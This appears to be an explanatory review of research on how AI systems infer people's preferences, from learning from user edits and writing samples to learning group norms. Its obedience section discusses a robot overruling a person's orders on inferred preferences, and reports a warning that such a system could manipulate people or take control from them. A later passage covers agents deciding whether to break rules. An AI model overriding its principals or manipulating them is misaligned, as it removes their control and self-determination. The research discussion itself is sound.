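The ranges cover two ways of training the fourth method. Learning the biases did better on average than assuming either fixed model. Shah and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the neural planner's errors outweighed the benefit, because exact planning did so well when its assumption was right or nearly right. Their figures support this conclusion for agents without random errors. With random errors, exact planning scored under 10% on two of the six kinds, so its precision was little use when its assumption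 was wrong.

The fourth method's score fell to around zero when it didn't start from a near-perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect this, since nothing then indicated to the system that the agents were trying to reach their goals rather than avoid them.

The experiment had no human participants, and the agents kept the same bias in every task. People's biases probably vary between tasks, since someone may plan a journey well and a dissertation badly. Someone also has to supply the "known goals". A researcher who says that a chess player's goal was to win is making a normative assumption, which is often safe but doesn't come from the data.

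### Should a robot ever disobey?

People sometimes give mistaken instructions. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses these cases to introduce a model of when a robot should follow an order.

In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. The person's preference is a set of weights on each action's features, as in the model of taxi drivers. The person knows the weights but is only Boltzmann-rational. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under that estimate.

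Inferring a preference from several orders can work better than obeying each one. Suppose someone always wants coffee the same way, either with or without sugar, but is half asleep and orders correctly only 80% of the time. A robot that obeys every order gets it right on 80% of mornings. If the two preferences were equally likely at the outset, a robot that makes whichever coffee the person has ordered more often is right 90% of the time after three orders, and 94% after five. The second robot does better because it uses several orders to correct for a slip in one of them.

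Milli and colleagues prove this in general. A robot that averages over the possible preferences, weighted by their probabilities, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. When people make more mistakes, the robot's advantage takes longer to appear but eventually grows larger. If the coffee drinker were right only 60% of the time, the robot would be right 68% of the time after five orders, although its accuracy could approach 100% with more orders.

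All of this requires the robot to have the right model of the person. Suppose the coffee drinker takes sugar on days they skip breakfast, but the robot's model has no feature for breakfast. The robot will treat the orders for sugar as mistakes and overrule them. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

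Extra features had a milder effect. A robot that also tracks the weather can explain an unusual order in more ways, so it obeys more at first. Over time, it learns that the weather doesn't matter and ends up doing better than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to notice that features are missing. It uses a simpler estimate, the set of weights that makes the orders most probable, with no prior. A robot that uses this estimate and has seen only one order will follow it, so long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The check has three steps:

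1. Obey the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. For each of the ten, work out whether the robot would have followed that order if it had seen no others.
3. If the answer is not almost always yes, keep obeying. Otherwise, start acting on the inferred preference.

A "no" in step 2 means the robot can't find any preference that would explain the order, which suggests that the person cares about something the robot can't represent. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Another advantage of the simpler estimate is that the robot acts the same way even if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is.

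The check would miss a person who errs in the same direction every time. If somebody always orders more food than they are glad to have eaten, their orders fit a preference for large meals well and give the robot no evidence of a mistake. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't Boltzmann-rational, and advise that robots lean towards obedience for now.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a robot that scores outcomes by a person's inferred preferences can raise its score by changing what the person does, as well as by declining bad orders. Their mild example is a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they like the product. They note that their formalism cannot yet represent a person's self-determination. A robot could therefore count taking control away from someone as serving them well.

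### What language models assume about people

A language model has assumptions about human choice that nobody wrote down, so the only way to find them is to test it. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five models in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3, for *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025).

The first test used records of people choosing between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. It covered 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The researchers asked the models which gamble a person would choose, then compared the models' answers with people's actual choices and with the gamble that had the higher expected value, or average payoff.

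When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with expected value, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with those real choices, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.64. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated less with expected value, at 0.41, but were no more accurate, partly because the model sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to the human participants' choices than its predictions for people had been.

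Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 may come from how the researchers made the comparison. With step-by-step reasoning, the models gave one answer for each problem, while the human figure was the share of people who chose each gamble, and a share can't perfectly match a yes-or-no answer. But the pattern still held, though slightly more weakly, when the models predicted the share directly.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues reversed the problem and had the models infer preferences from choices. They used an earlier psychology experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, someone who takes one red sweet over a blue and a green one together probably likes red more than someone offered only the red. The models compared the choices in pairs, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation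 of 0.97 with the human ranking. Both rankings were close to a Bayesian calculation that treats the chooser as largely rational, with correlations of about 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for people. Correlations were lower in a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, though GPT-4o still matched people well, at 0.87.

People also interpret each other as more rational than they are, and the models did too. If a model misreads someone's impulsive purchase as a considered choice and writes that down as a preference, another person checking the description may well find it convincing because they would have made the same mistake, so the buyer is better placed to object.

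All five models are now old, and the newer evidence is less direct. The closest later test used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others guess at random, the average will be around 50 and the best answer about 33. If the others have also worked that out, the best answer is about 22, and each further step of reasoning brings it closer to zero. *Strategizing with AI* (2025), an early version of the study, explains that researchers use the game to measure how many steps a player takes. A good player also has to judge how many steps the others will take.

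The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that the later version included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models expected their human opponents to be more logical than they were, whether those opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart".

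Several studies of newer models measured what the models themselves chose, not what they expect people to choose. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure amount and 3% of the time when it was lower. For the older GPT-4o mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. One exception is GPT-4.1, which gambled about as often as people did in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), while the other models tested did not.

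A model could choose rationally and still predict people's irrational choices, as a good economist does, but models asked to play the part of people don't do this reliably. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models in place of the participants in business experiments. The models showed the same kinds of bias as people, but on average came closer to the ideal decision. GPT-4 and a version of Qwen behaved most like people, so the study doesn't settle how the newest models would do.

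Models can also get people's reasons wrong. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), models simulated why people liked or disliked a proposed product. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect them well enough. A simulated respondent might count the same ingredients in the product's favour because the product description did. The reasons people actually gave predicted their responses better than the reasons the models made up. A model asked to explain someone's choice in words could make the same error and write down the reason expected for that kind of choice.

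### When there is no settled preference to find

People may construct their preferences as they choose, rather than already having preferences for the system to find. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of research on this idea. The main evidence is that two ways of asking can give opposite answers when they should give the same one. Lichtenstein and Slovic give choosing and pricing as an example in a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*.

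Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90. In a typical reversal, someone chooses the first bet when offered both, but asks a higher price to sell the second. Either the choice or the price could be the mistake, and we can't tell which from their behaviour. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and here the person may not know the answer either.

A preference that someone has just constructed may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to where they started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people build preferences for the decision at hand, without committing themselves for the future. If so, an assistant that asks several questions in one sitting may get consistent answers that still don't predict what the person will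 want tomorrow.

Some preferences are more stable. Someone who has washed their apples for thirty years will probably wash the next one, however the question comes up. A system can look for such preferences by checking whether they persist across days and different ways of asking. If a preference doesn't persist, the system can only predict choices under particular conditions, and its description should include those conditions. "Chose the shorter summary when shown two side by side" is a safer description than "prefers short summaries", because the same person might ask for more detail if they saw the short one alone.

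When someone forms a preference during the exchange, the assistant's question helps shape it. Someone who has never thought about the length of summaries may start to care about it because the assistant offered a long one and a short one. Even if the assistant reports their answer accurately, it can't claim that they had this preference before it asked.

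## How does a language model turn a few edits or writing samples into a description of what someone wants?

People who write with a language model often correct its draft themselves instead of asking for another. Their corrections are evidence of what they wanted and require no extra effort. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a test of whether a model can learn from such edits, and CIPHER, a method in which the model writes down the preference that would explain them.

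### Guessing the reason for an edit

CIPHER keeps a store of short preference descriptions, each linked to the document it came from. When a new document arrives, it works like this:

1. Find the stored documents most similar to the new one.
2. Merge their preference descriptions into one.
3. Write a draft that follows the merged description.
4. Let the user edit the draft.
5. If the user changed a lot, ask the model what preference would explain the changes, and store the answer. If they changed little or nothing, store the merged description again.

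The second half of step 5 is needed because a model asked to explain an absence of edits will output that the user has no preference, when the description was right. Looking up similar documents allows for people who want different things in different settings, such as a formal email to a manager and a chatty one to a friend.

In PRELUDE's main tests, GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages. Another copy of GPT-4 either summarized 200 documents or wrote 200 emails from notes, without being told which kind of document it had. The score was the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

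The best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. Putting the earlier edits directly into the prompt reduced editing by about 20% for summaries and hardly at all for emails. Using a single description for every kind of document led to more editing of summaries than learning nothing did.

The descriptions were less impressive than the drafts. Gao and colleagues checked whether each description was closer to the user's hidden preference for that kind of document than to the same user's preferences for other kinds. For the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing on emails, the descriptions passed only 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The other versions passed more often.

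Gao and colleagues chose written descriptions partly because training a separate model for every user would be expensive and could invalidate a model's safety testing. A later paper, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), instead describes several ways to train a model on edits, including teaching it to reproduce the edited text and using DPO to make it prefer the edited text to its own draft. Both are forms of implicit learning.

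### Testing the guess by writing with it

CIPHER prompts the language model to explain each edit once, and the first explanation is often generic. For film reviews, where the simulated user wanted questions and answers, an early description included a "clear, and concise writing style", which would suit almost anyone, and a later one included the question-and-answer format. The writing tool in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) also uses a single pass, in which GPT-4o reads a short sample of someone's writing and extracts five characteristics, such as tone and formality.

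Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, had the model test its description by writing with it. Their 2025 successor, PROSE, uses the same idea. Both methods learn from texts the person wrote without seeing a draft. PROSE works as follows:

1. Write a draft from the current description.
2. Compare it with what the person wrote for the same task, and revise the description to account for the differences.
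3. Write a new draft from the revised description and compare again. Stop when the draft matches the person's text, the description no longer changes, or the limit on revisions is reached (five in the experiments).
4. Split every version of the description into separate components.
5. Score each component against the person's earlier texts, from −2 if a text strongly contradicts it to +2 if a text strongly confirms it. Drop any component whose average is below a threshold.
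6. Store the remaining components with the new text. For the next task, retrieve those from up to three relevant texts and merge them.

### One writer's emails

Suppose Priya organises the volunteers at a community garden, and the system has seen two of her emails:

> Morning all. Tap's fixed, so no more buckets. Hoses are in the blue shed. See you there, P

> Hi all. Slugs got the lettuces, so we're replanting on Sunday at 9. Bring a trowel. See you there, P

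Its description so far is "Use short sentences. Be informal." Priya now has to tell people that compost is arriving at 10 on Saturday, that it needs unloading, and that the car park is closed, so they should park in the lane. The system writes:

> Hi everyone! Compost is coming on Saturday at 10. We'd love your help unloading it! The car park is closed. Please park in the lane.

Priya, who hasn't seen this draft, writes:

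> Hi all. Compost comes Saturday at 10 and it won't shift itself. Car park's shut, so use the lane. See you there, P

The model compares the two and adds "Avoid exclamation marks", "End with 'See you there, P'" and "Joke about the work". Its next draft is closer:

> Hi all. Compost comes Saturday at 10. Your back will never forgive you. The car park is closed. Park in the lane. See you there, P

Priya tends to link a piece of news to what people should do about it, and this draft doesn't. The model adds "Give the news, then what it means for people, joined by 'so'". It also adds "Tell people where to park". After another draft it finds nothing more to change, so it splits up the description and scores the components against the two earlier emails. With a threshold of 0.5, the results might be:

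| Component | Tap email | Slug email | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use short sentences | +2 | +2 | 2 | Keep |
| Be informal | +2 | +2 | 2 | Keep |
| Avoid exclamation marks | +1 | +1 | 1 | Keep |
| End with "See you there, P" | +2 | +2 | 2 | Keep |
| News, then what it means, joined by "so" | +2 | +2 | 2 | Keep |
| Joke about the work | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drop |
| Tell people where to park | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drop |

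The system is right to drop the parking rule, because it came from the content of one email. The joke is harder to judge, because Priya may like to joke when she is asking people to do something heavy, and emails about taps and slugs can't show whether she does. At this step, the system can easily lose a preference that applies only in some situations.

The scoring also made mistakes in the real experiments. One simulated user liked rhetorical questions, and the model inferred the component "Use rhetorical questions sparingly". The scoring step dropped the whole component because the user asked rhetorical questions often, so the description lost the correct part, "use rhetorical questions", along with the incorrect "sparingly".

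Splitting the description is meant to limit such losses, since one wrong phrase in an unsplit description could cause the rest of it to be lost too. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues removed the splitting step from PREDICT, the average quality of the writing hardly changed, but the results varied more from run to run.

PREDICT was also tested on a task with no writing. A simulated user moved around a small grid, collecting objects whose colour or shape they liked and avoiding others. PREDICT wrote down the user's likes and dislikes, and a route-planning program acted on them. This achieved about 69% of the improvement possible from knowing the true preferences, while a neural network trained to copy the user's moves achieved about 3%. However, the network had to learn how to navigate as well as what to collect, so not all of that gap is due to the written preferences.

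### What was wrong with the first test

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that PRELUDE's score for descriptions was only loosely related to its score for writing. They gave a model every possible subset of each user's true preferences. If both scores worked well, writing based on more accurate descriptions should have needed much less editing. The correlation was −0.43, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation.

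Part of the problem was that counting edits could score a system that got the preference completely wrong above one that got it right. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a model write two haikus about hot dogs from the same instruction, and one plain sentence about hot dogs from a different instruction. Turning the first haiku into the second took 17 edits, while turning it into the plain sentence took 16.

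The score for descriptions was also flawed. It depended only on which preference a description was closest to, so a half-right description could score the same as an entirely right one. On PRELUDE's emails, an empty description scored 25% and PROSE scored 1%, even though PROSE's emails fitted the preferences better.

Learning from edits also let the system's own errors into the evidence. In another hot dog example, a system wrongly guesses that the user wants questions and answers. The simulated user, who wants something for young children, simplifies the words but leaves the questions in. When the same simulated user writes about hot dogs from scratch, the text contains no questions. A system that learned from the edited version could therefore mistake the questions for the user's preference.

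The hidden preferences were another weakness. Some were vague ("skillful foreshadowing"), some described what models do anyway ("clear"), and four of the five sets for summaries included brevity or something close to it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a replacement called PLUME, which keeps the two tasks but has the simulated user write each text from scratch. Every user has four preferences, chosen because a model wouldn't follow them by default. One user wants rhyme, modern slang, semicolons wherever possible and the style of a screenplay. GPT-4o rates how similar the inferred description is to the true preferences, from 0 to 4, and how well the system's text shows each true preference, from −2 to 2. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.73.

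Some of this improvement may come from using the same model for both ratings. PLUME is also easier than PRELUDE in one respect, because the system is told which user it is writing for and doesn't have to infer which set of preferences applies. Researchers were still using PLUME in 2026, though not always to test inference. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) takes PLUME's preferences as given and tests whether adjusting a model's internal activity can make its writing follow them.

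### How well PROSE worked

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME with four models, five simulated users for summaries and four for emails. The system saw five texts from each user, and the researchers ran everything five times. They reported improvements on a scale where 0 is the quality of writing with no description and 100 is the quality with the true preferences. PROSE's 33% gain over CIPHER is a gain of 33 points on this scale. Converting their averages gives these figures, with the models in order of their scores on a general knowledge test:

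| Model | CIPHER | PROSE | Samples in the prompt | PROSE plus samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 | 59 | 85 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46 | 74 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46 | 78 | 85 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 83 | 82 | 91 |
| Average | 40 | 73 | 84 | 88 |

Most of PROSE's gain over CIPHER came from better prompts. A stripped-down PROSE, which made one guess and checked nothing, was the same method as CIPHER with better prompts, and it scored 61. Rewording the prompts therefore added about 21 points, and the new steps, redrafting and scoring, together added about 12.

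Tests of other versions of the method show which steps helped. A version with the whole drafting process scored about 15 points higher than one that read only the user's text. About half of this gain came from allowing several revisions, and the rest from having a draft to compare with and from writing a new draft after each revision. Scoring the components against earlier texts added less than 2 points. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that the components removed by this scoring were mostly harmless, since they described what the model would do anyway or had no bearing on the next task. The full method used about six times as many tokens as the stripped-down one.

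The descriptions improved much less than the writing did. PROSE's averaged 1.49 out of 4 for similarity to the true preferences, and CIPHER's averaged 1.44 to 1.46. This may be partly because PROSE's descriptions were longer than the true preferences (about 490 characters versus 120 with GPT-4o), so a judge could mark them down for extra material that didn't make the writing worse. But a user who opened the file would also have to read that material and work out which parts were about them.

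The order of the components also mattered. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted them by length before merging them, performance fell by 11%, although the list contained the same components. A user who reorganized their description might therefore make the results worse without changing its meaning.

On average, PROSE alone did worse than in-context learning from the user's samples. With GPT-4o, PROSE scored slightly higher, 1.35 to 1.32 on the scale from −2 to 2, but that gap is too small to show that PROSE is better, since it did better on emails and worse on summaries. In-context learning worked about equally well with all four models, while PROSE improved a great deal as the models got stronger. All four models are now old, and if the trend continued, a current model might do better with a description than with the samples, though four models are too few to establish that.

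In-context learning was better at copying a format, such as a tweet or a screenplay, while PROSE was better at tones such as "sharply critical". PROSE tended to reduce a format to approximate rules, such as using one or two hashtags. Combining the two methods gained almost 9 points over in-context learning with GPT-4o and about 4 on average, but made no improvement with the smallest model. A description alone uses about a tenth of the prompt tokens that samples do, and the combination loses that saving. The model also may not follow a user's correction to the description if the old samples are still in the prompt.

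### When GPT-4o plays the user

In the PLUME experiments, GPT-4o wrote the user's texts, judged the results, and was also one of the models tested. When writing as the user, it was told to "heavily emphasize" the preferences it was given. A real person who likes semicolons doesn't use them everywhere they would fit, so PLUME's simulated users probably leave clearer evidence of their preferences than people do.

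Sixteen people compared some of the outputs and preferred PROSE with samples to samples alone 69.4% of the time, and to CIPHER 91.8% of the time. In a small comparison by Gao and colleagues, seven people preferred CIPHER's text to text from in-context learning in 73.3% of pairs. These results suggest that human readers can see the improvements. But the texts were written for simulated users, so no one judged whether a system had learned their own preferences.

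In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with human and LLM-simulated users. The users edited summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit a particular audience. In one condition, GPT-4o kept a written list of the user's preferences and updated it after every edit. In another, it saw the five most recent pairs of drafts and edits. In a third, it learned nothing from the edits.

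When GPT-4o acted as the user, both ways of learning helped after one edited summary but improved no further. When people did the editing, the drafts did not improve significantly over ten summaries, either with in-context learning or without any learning. Drafts based on a written list needed less editing by the end, but Gröner and Chiou doubt that the method was the reason. Only eight people were in that group, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. The page also loaded more slowly for them, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method gave people any benefit.

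The edits help explain the difference. When the audience was children, summaries edited by GPT-4o averaged 157 tokens, while those edited by people averaged 88. Gröner and Chiou describe GPT-4o's style as more extreme and more consistent than people's, which makes it easier to infer. Another problem was in the written lists, where one entry recorded that the user had "shortened the summary significantly" but gave no length, and later summaries didn't get shorter. PROSE's redrafting might catch this kind of failure, because the next draft would still be too long, but the study didn't include PROSE.

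The study was small, analysing 30 of the 76 people it recruited. It used an old model and left out CIPHER's search for similar documents. It also assigned people an audience, so it didn't test their personal taste. It is still a good reason to distrust the size of gains measured on simulated users, and perhaps to doubt that a simple written list helps at all.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models also struggled to imitate real everyday authors when given a few writing samples and no description of the authors' style. PLUME's simulated users, with their rhymes and hashtags, are much easier to copy.

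### Edits or samples?

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied how much of a person's style gets into their edits. They had 81 people edit a model's drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, and write other texts without help. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by a model that identifies authors, but the edited texts remained closer to the drafting model's style than to the person's unassisted writing.

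This supports the decision to have PLUME's users write from scratch. Edits can also mislead when they correct facts. Participants said they had made such corrections in about 31% of the edited texts, and one changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". A system that infers a preference from every change might turn a correction like that into a rule about style.

But the participants thought their edited texts represented them as well as the texts they had written alone. They may not have noticed traces of the model's style, or may not have cared about them. The style measure may also have underestimated the match, because it compared texts written for different tasks. If people were content with the result, their unassisted writing doesn't show how they want an assistant to write for them. Most of them (58 of 81) said they would rather edit a draft in future than write alone, and they might not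 have needed a system that imitated their old emails perfectly.

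## Can an assistant learn a group's unwritten rules by watching its members?

CIPHER and PROSE each describe one person. An assistant that works for a group, such as an office or a shared house, also needs to know the group's norms, which members may follow for years without putting into words. Constitutional AI avoids this problem by having people write the principles in advance. Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Social Contract AI*, point out that such principles may favour the people who write them, and may not settle what to do when a request is ambiguous or unfamiliar. They propose giving the assistant one fixed instruction, the meta-principle, to find out the group's norms or preferences. The assistant then writes its own policy from what it observes and revises it as it sees more.

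### Agreements that nobody discussed

The proposal draws on a theory from *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014), which suggests that people coordinate without written rules by doing what they would agree to do if they could openly bargain. Suppose two people must each choose Hi or Lo without communicating. They win a prize only if their choices match, and the prize for Hi is bigger. In standard game theory, both matching pairs are stable because neither player gains by switching alone, so the theory doesn't explain why people pick Hi. If the two could talk, they would agree on Hi at once, and because this is obvious to both of them, they can choose Hi without talking.

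People wouldn't always agree on the option with the largest total. If one option gives 10 to the first player and 1 to the second, and another gives them 5 each, the first option has the larger total, but the second player would never accept it. Misyak and Chater provisionally measure a bargain by multiplying the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement, a method that comes from the mathematician John Nash. If both would get nothing without an agreement, the uneven option scores 10 × 1 = 10 and the even one scores 5 × 5 = 25.

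Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot*, compares virtual bargaining to case law, because each new agreement draws on past ones and sets a precedent for later ones. Over time the precedents become rules, such as joining the back of a queue. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, extend the theory to moral judgement, arguing that many moral rules are shortcuts to the agreements people would reach if they had time to negotiate. If you are hungry and a colleague keeps granola bars in her desk, you can decide whether to take one by imagining what she would say if you asked. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues describe, someone could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was away and unreachable. Participants tended to find this acceptable if the neighbour's share of the money was large enough that the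 neighbour would have agreed.

"Inverting a model of agreement" means inferring the wishes and circumstances that led to an agreement from the agreement itself. It resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but uses a model of how people reach agreements instead of a model of how one person chooses. Suppose some housemates never run the washing machine after ten at night. An observer might infer that the walls are thin and somebody sleeps lightly, and so predict that the housemates would also object to a drill at midnight. An assistant that copied only the rule about the washing machine could not make that prediction.

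### Learning to divide money

Fränken and colleagues tested Social Contract AI in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide something, such as $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything.

Copies of GPT-4 (the version called gpt-4-0314) played every part. The simulated users followed a one-line policy such as "be selfish when making offers", while the assistant started with a random policy. Each simulation then went through this loop five times:

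1. The users play eight games with each other. The assistant plays two games with users, once as proposer and once as responder.
2. A separate copy of the model reads the record of these games and the assistant's current policy.
3. If the assistant behaved differently from the users, that copy rewrites the policy to make the assistant match them.
4. The assistant plays the next round using the new policy, without access to the earlier games or the meta-principle.

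This is a strict form of explicit inference, since the policy is the assistant's only source of information about the users. The prompt for step 3 included a request for a short, general principle that didn't mention the game, encouragement for the model to push the assistant "to the extreme", and a warning that the users might not all share the same principle.

The researchers ran 20 simulations for each setting and measured the share the proposer offered. Selfish users offered nothing and altruistic users offered everything. The assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision.

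In some simulations, the users had different policies. When 80% of them were selfish and 20% altruistic, the assistant ended up with a selfish policy in about 80% of the simulations and an altruistic one in the rest. The split across simulations also roughly matched the split among users when the group was evenly divided or mostly altruistic.

The assistant learned more slowly when the way users spoke didn't match their offers. One altruist gave away all of a $16 pot while calling the other player an "ungrateful swine". With users like this, the assistant moved towards generous offers but didn't fully match the users within five rounds. Selfish users who flattered the other player had a similar effect.

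### What the assistant learned, and what it missed

The quick match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fränken and colleagues had turned off the model's randomness, so simulated users with the same policy behaved identically. A real person who usually shares evenly might offer less after a bad day. Real people's motives can also be unclear, since someone who offers half may want to be fair or may fear that the responder will reject anything lower. Watching them divide money with someone who can't refuse would help separate these motives. The published results cover only the offers players made, but a sharing norm also covers which offers people reject.

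An 80% chance that a whole group is selfish is different from a group in which 80% of members are selfish. More observation should reduce uncertainty about whether the whole group is selfish, but it would only confirm that a mixed group is mixed. Taken together, the simulations of mixed groups reflected the mix, but each one ended with a single policy that followed one norm and left out the other.

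Anyone using such an assistant gets one policy, not the average of 20 simulations. If 80% of the group follows the selfish policy and the assistant has an 80% chance of learning it, the assistant will match a randomly chosen member 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An assistant that always followed the majority would match 80% of the time, and one that knew each member's policy could match all of them. Fränken and colleagues suggest prompting the assistant to learn several policies within one simulation, but they didn't test this.

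The assistant also had trouble with unfamiliar goods. After learning a selfish policy from games about dollars, it made selfish offers of dollars, but when it had to divide grams of medicine, its offers depended heavily on its prior, which the researchers had arbitrarily set to altruistic. This was a failure in the simulation, where the users' policy was to be selfish with everything, but it might not be one with real people, because games about dollars are weak evidence about medicine, just as an engineer's reward function for grass and dirt is weak evidence about lava.

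In a separate exploratory run, the researchers asked the assistant for its reasons. Although its policy was to put itself first, it offered the responder 22 of 33 litres of baby formula, explaining that infants needed it. Many people would approve of that exception, but the policy didn't mention any, so someone who had read it would have expected a selfish offer.

### Did anyone agree to it?

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contract as an agreement that people enter without deception or coercion because each expects to be better off than without it. The selfish norm fails this test in any single game, because a responder offered nothing gains nothing by accepting. On Nash's measure, keeping the whole $10 scores 10 × 0 = 0, while an even split scores 5 × 5 = 25. So the assistant learned a norm that virtual bargaining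 wouldn't predict.

Players who took turns as proposer might still agree to follow the selfish norm over many games, since each would expect to keep everything half the time. An observer can't tell from their offers alone whether they have made such an agreement. In the simulations, the players had made no agreement, because the researchers had assigned their policies.

Calling the majority's behaviour a contract is even harder to justify when some members follow a different norm. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adopts the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's version of contractualism, which tests a principle by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject it. The altruistic 20% could object that the selfish policy leaves every responder with nothing, and their objection is no less reasonable because they are outnumbered.

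Even a real agreement may not be fair. Levine and colleagues describe a worker who accepts very low pay and very poor conditions because they have no better option. The worker gains from the deal, but many people would still think it wrong. An assistant watching this workplace would see people following the rules each day, but not whether they could afford to leave.

An assistant could instead try to work out what people would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested this with 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, such as by opening a protected file when its owner couldn't be reached. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, so the person the rule protected would probably consent. Models prompted to simulate a negotiation got nearly all of these cases right, while those prompted to apply rules did poorly, though the negotiation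 prompt also produced the longest answers.

The researchers used the same theory to write the cases and decide the correct answers, so the test shows that models can apply the theory but not that real people would consent. Simulating a negotiation also requires knowing what each person wants, which the assistant would still have to infer.

### Measuring approval

People sometimes follow a practice they dislike, so their approval may be a better guide to what they would agree to than their behaviour. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ValueScope*, measured approval in 13 communities on the discussion site Reddit, covering gender, politics, science and finance. They looked at six qualities of comments: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. For most of these, the method works as follows:

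1. A language model rewrites a real comment in several versions that differ in one quality, such as formality, but keep the same content.
2. A second model places each version on a scale for that quality.
3. A third model, trained on votes in that community, predicts each version's upvotes minus its downvotes.
4. The researchers attribute the change in predicted votes to the change in that quality.

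In their illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. Repeating this for many comments gives a curve of the community's approval at each level of formality. In the politics communities, approval was about the same for neutral and formal comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. The one-line policy "be formal" would leave out the fact that neutral comments do about as well.

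The same people also adapted their style to different communities. Users of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profane slang and aggressive trading, wrote significantly differently when they posted in r/stocks. An assistant that described a user's style from one forum could therefore misdescribe that user's style in the other.

The vote predictor identified the more popular of two real comments 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The curves are less certain, because they depend on predicted votes for rewritten comments that no community member had seen. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only approval, not which behaviour members think is typical.

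Net votes can also hide a minority. A comment with 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes gets the same score as one with 60 upvotes and no downvotes. Park and colleagues estimated the consensus on each norm, and found that norms that people felt strongly about but had little consensus on tended to change more afterwards. But strength of feeling and consensus explained at most 28% of the variation in how much norms changed.

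### Newer models in group chats

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether eight models could pick up a norm from a group chat. In one example, a group of friends responds to bad news with a practical next step or a question about the cause, and a newcomer who offers sympathy would seem awkward. Each of the 38 test chats included two or three demonstrations of an unstated norm, and the model then had to write the next message. It passed if at least two of its three attempts followed the norm.

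| Model | No hint | Told that a norm may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 32% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 37% | 26% |
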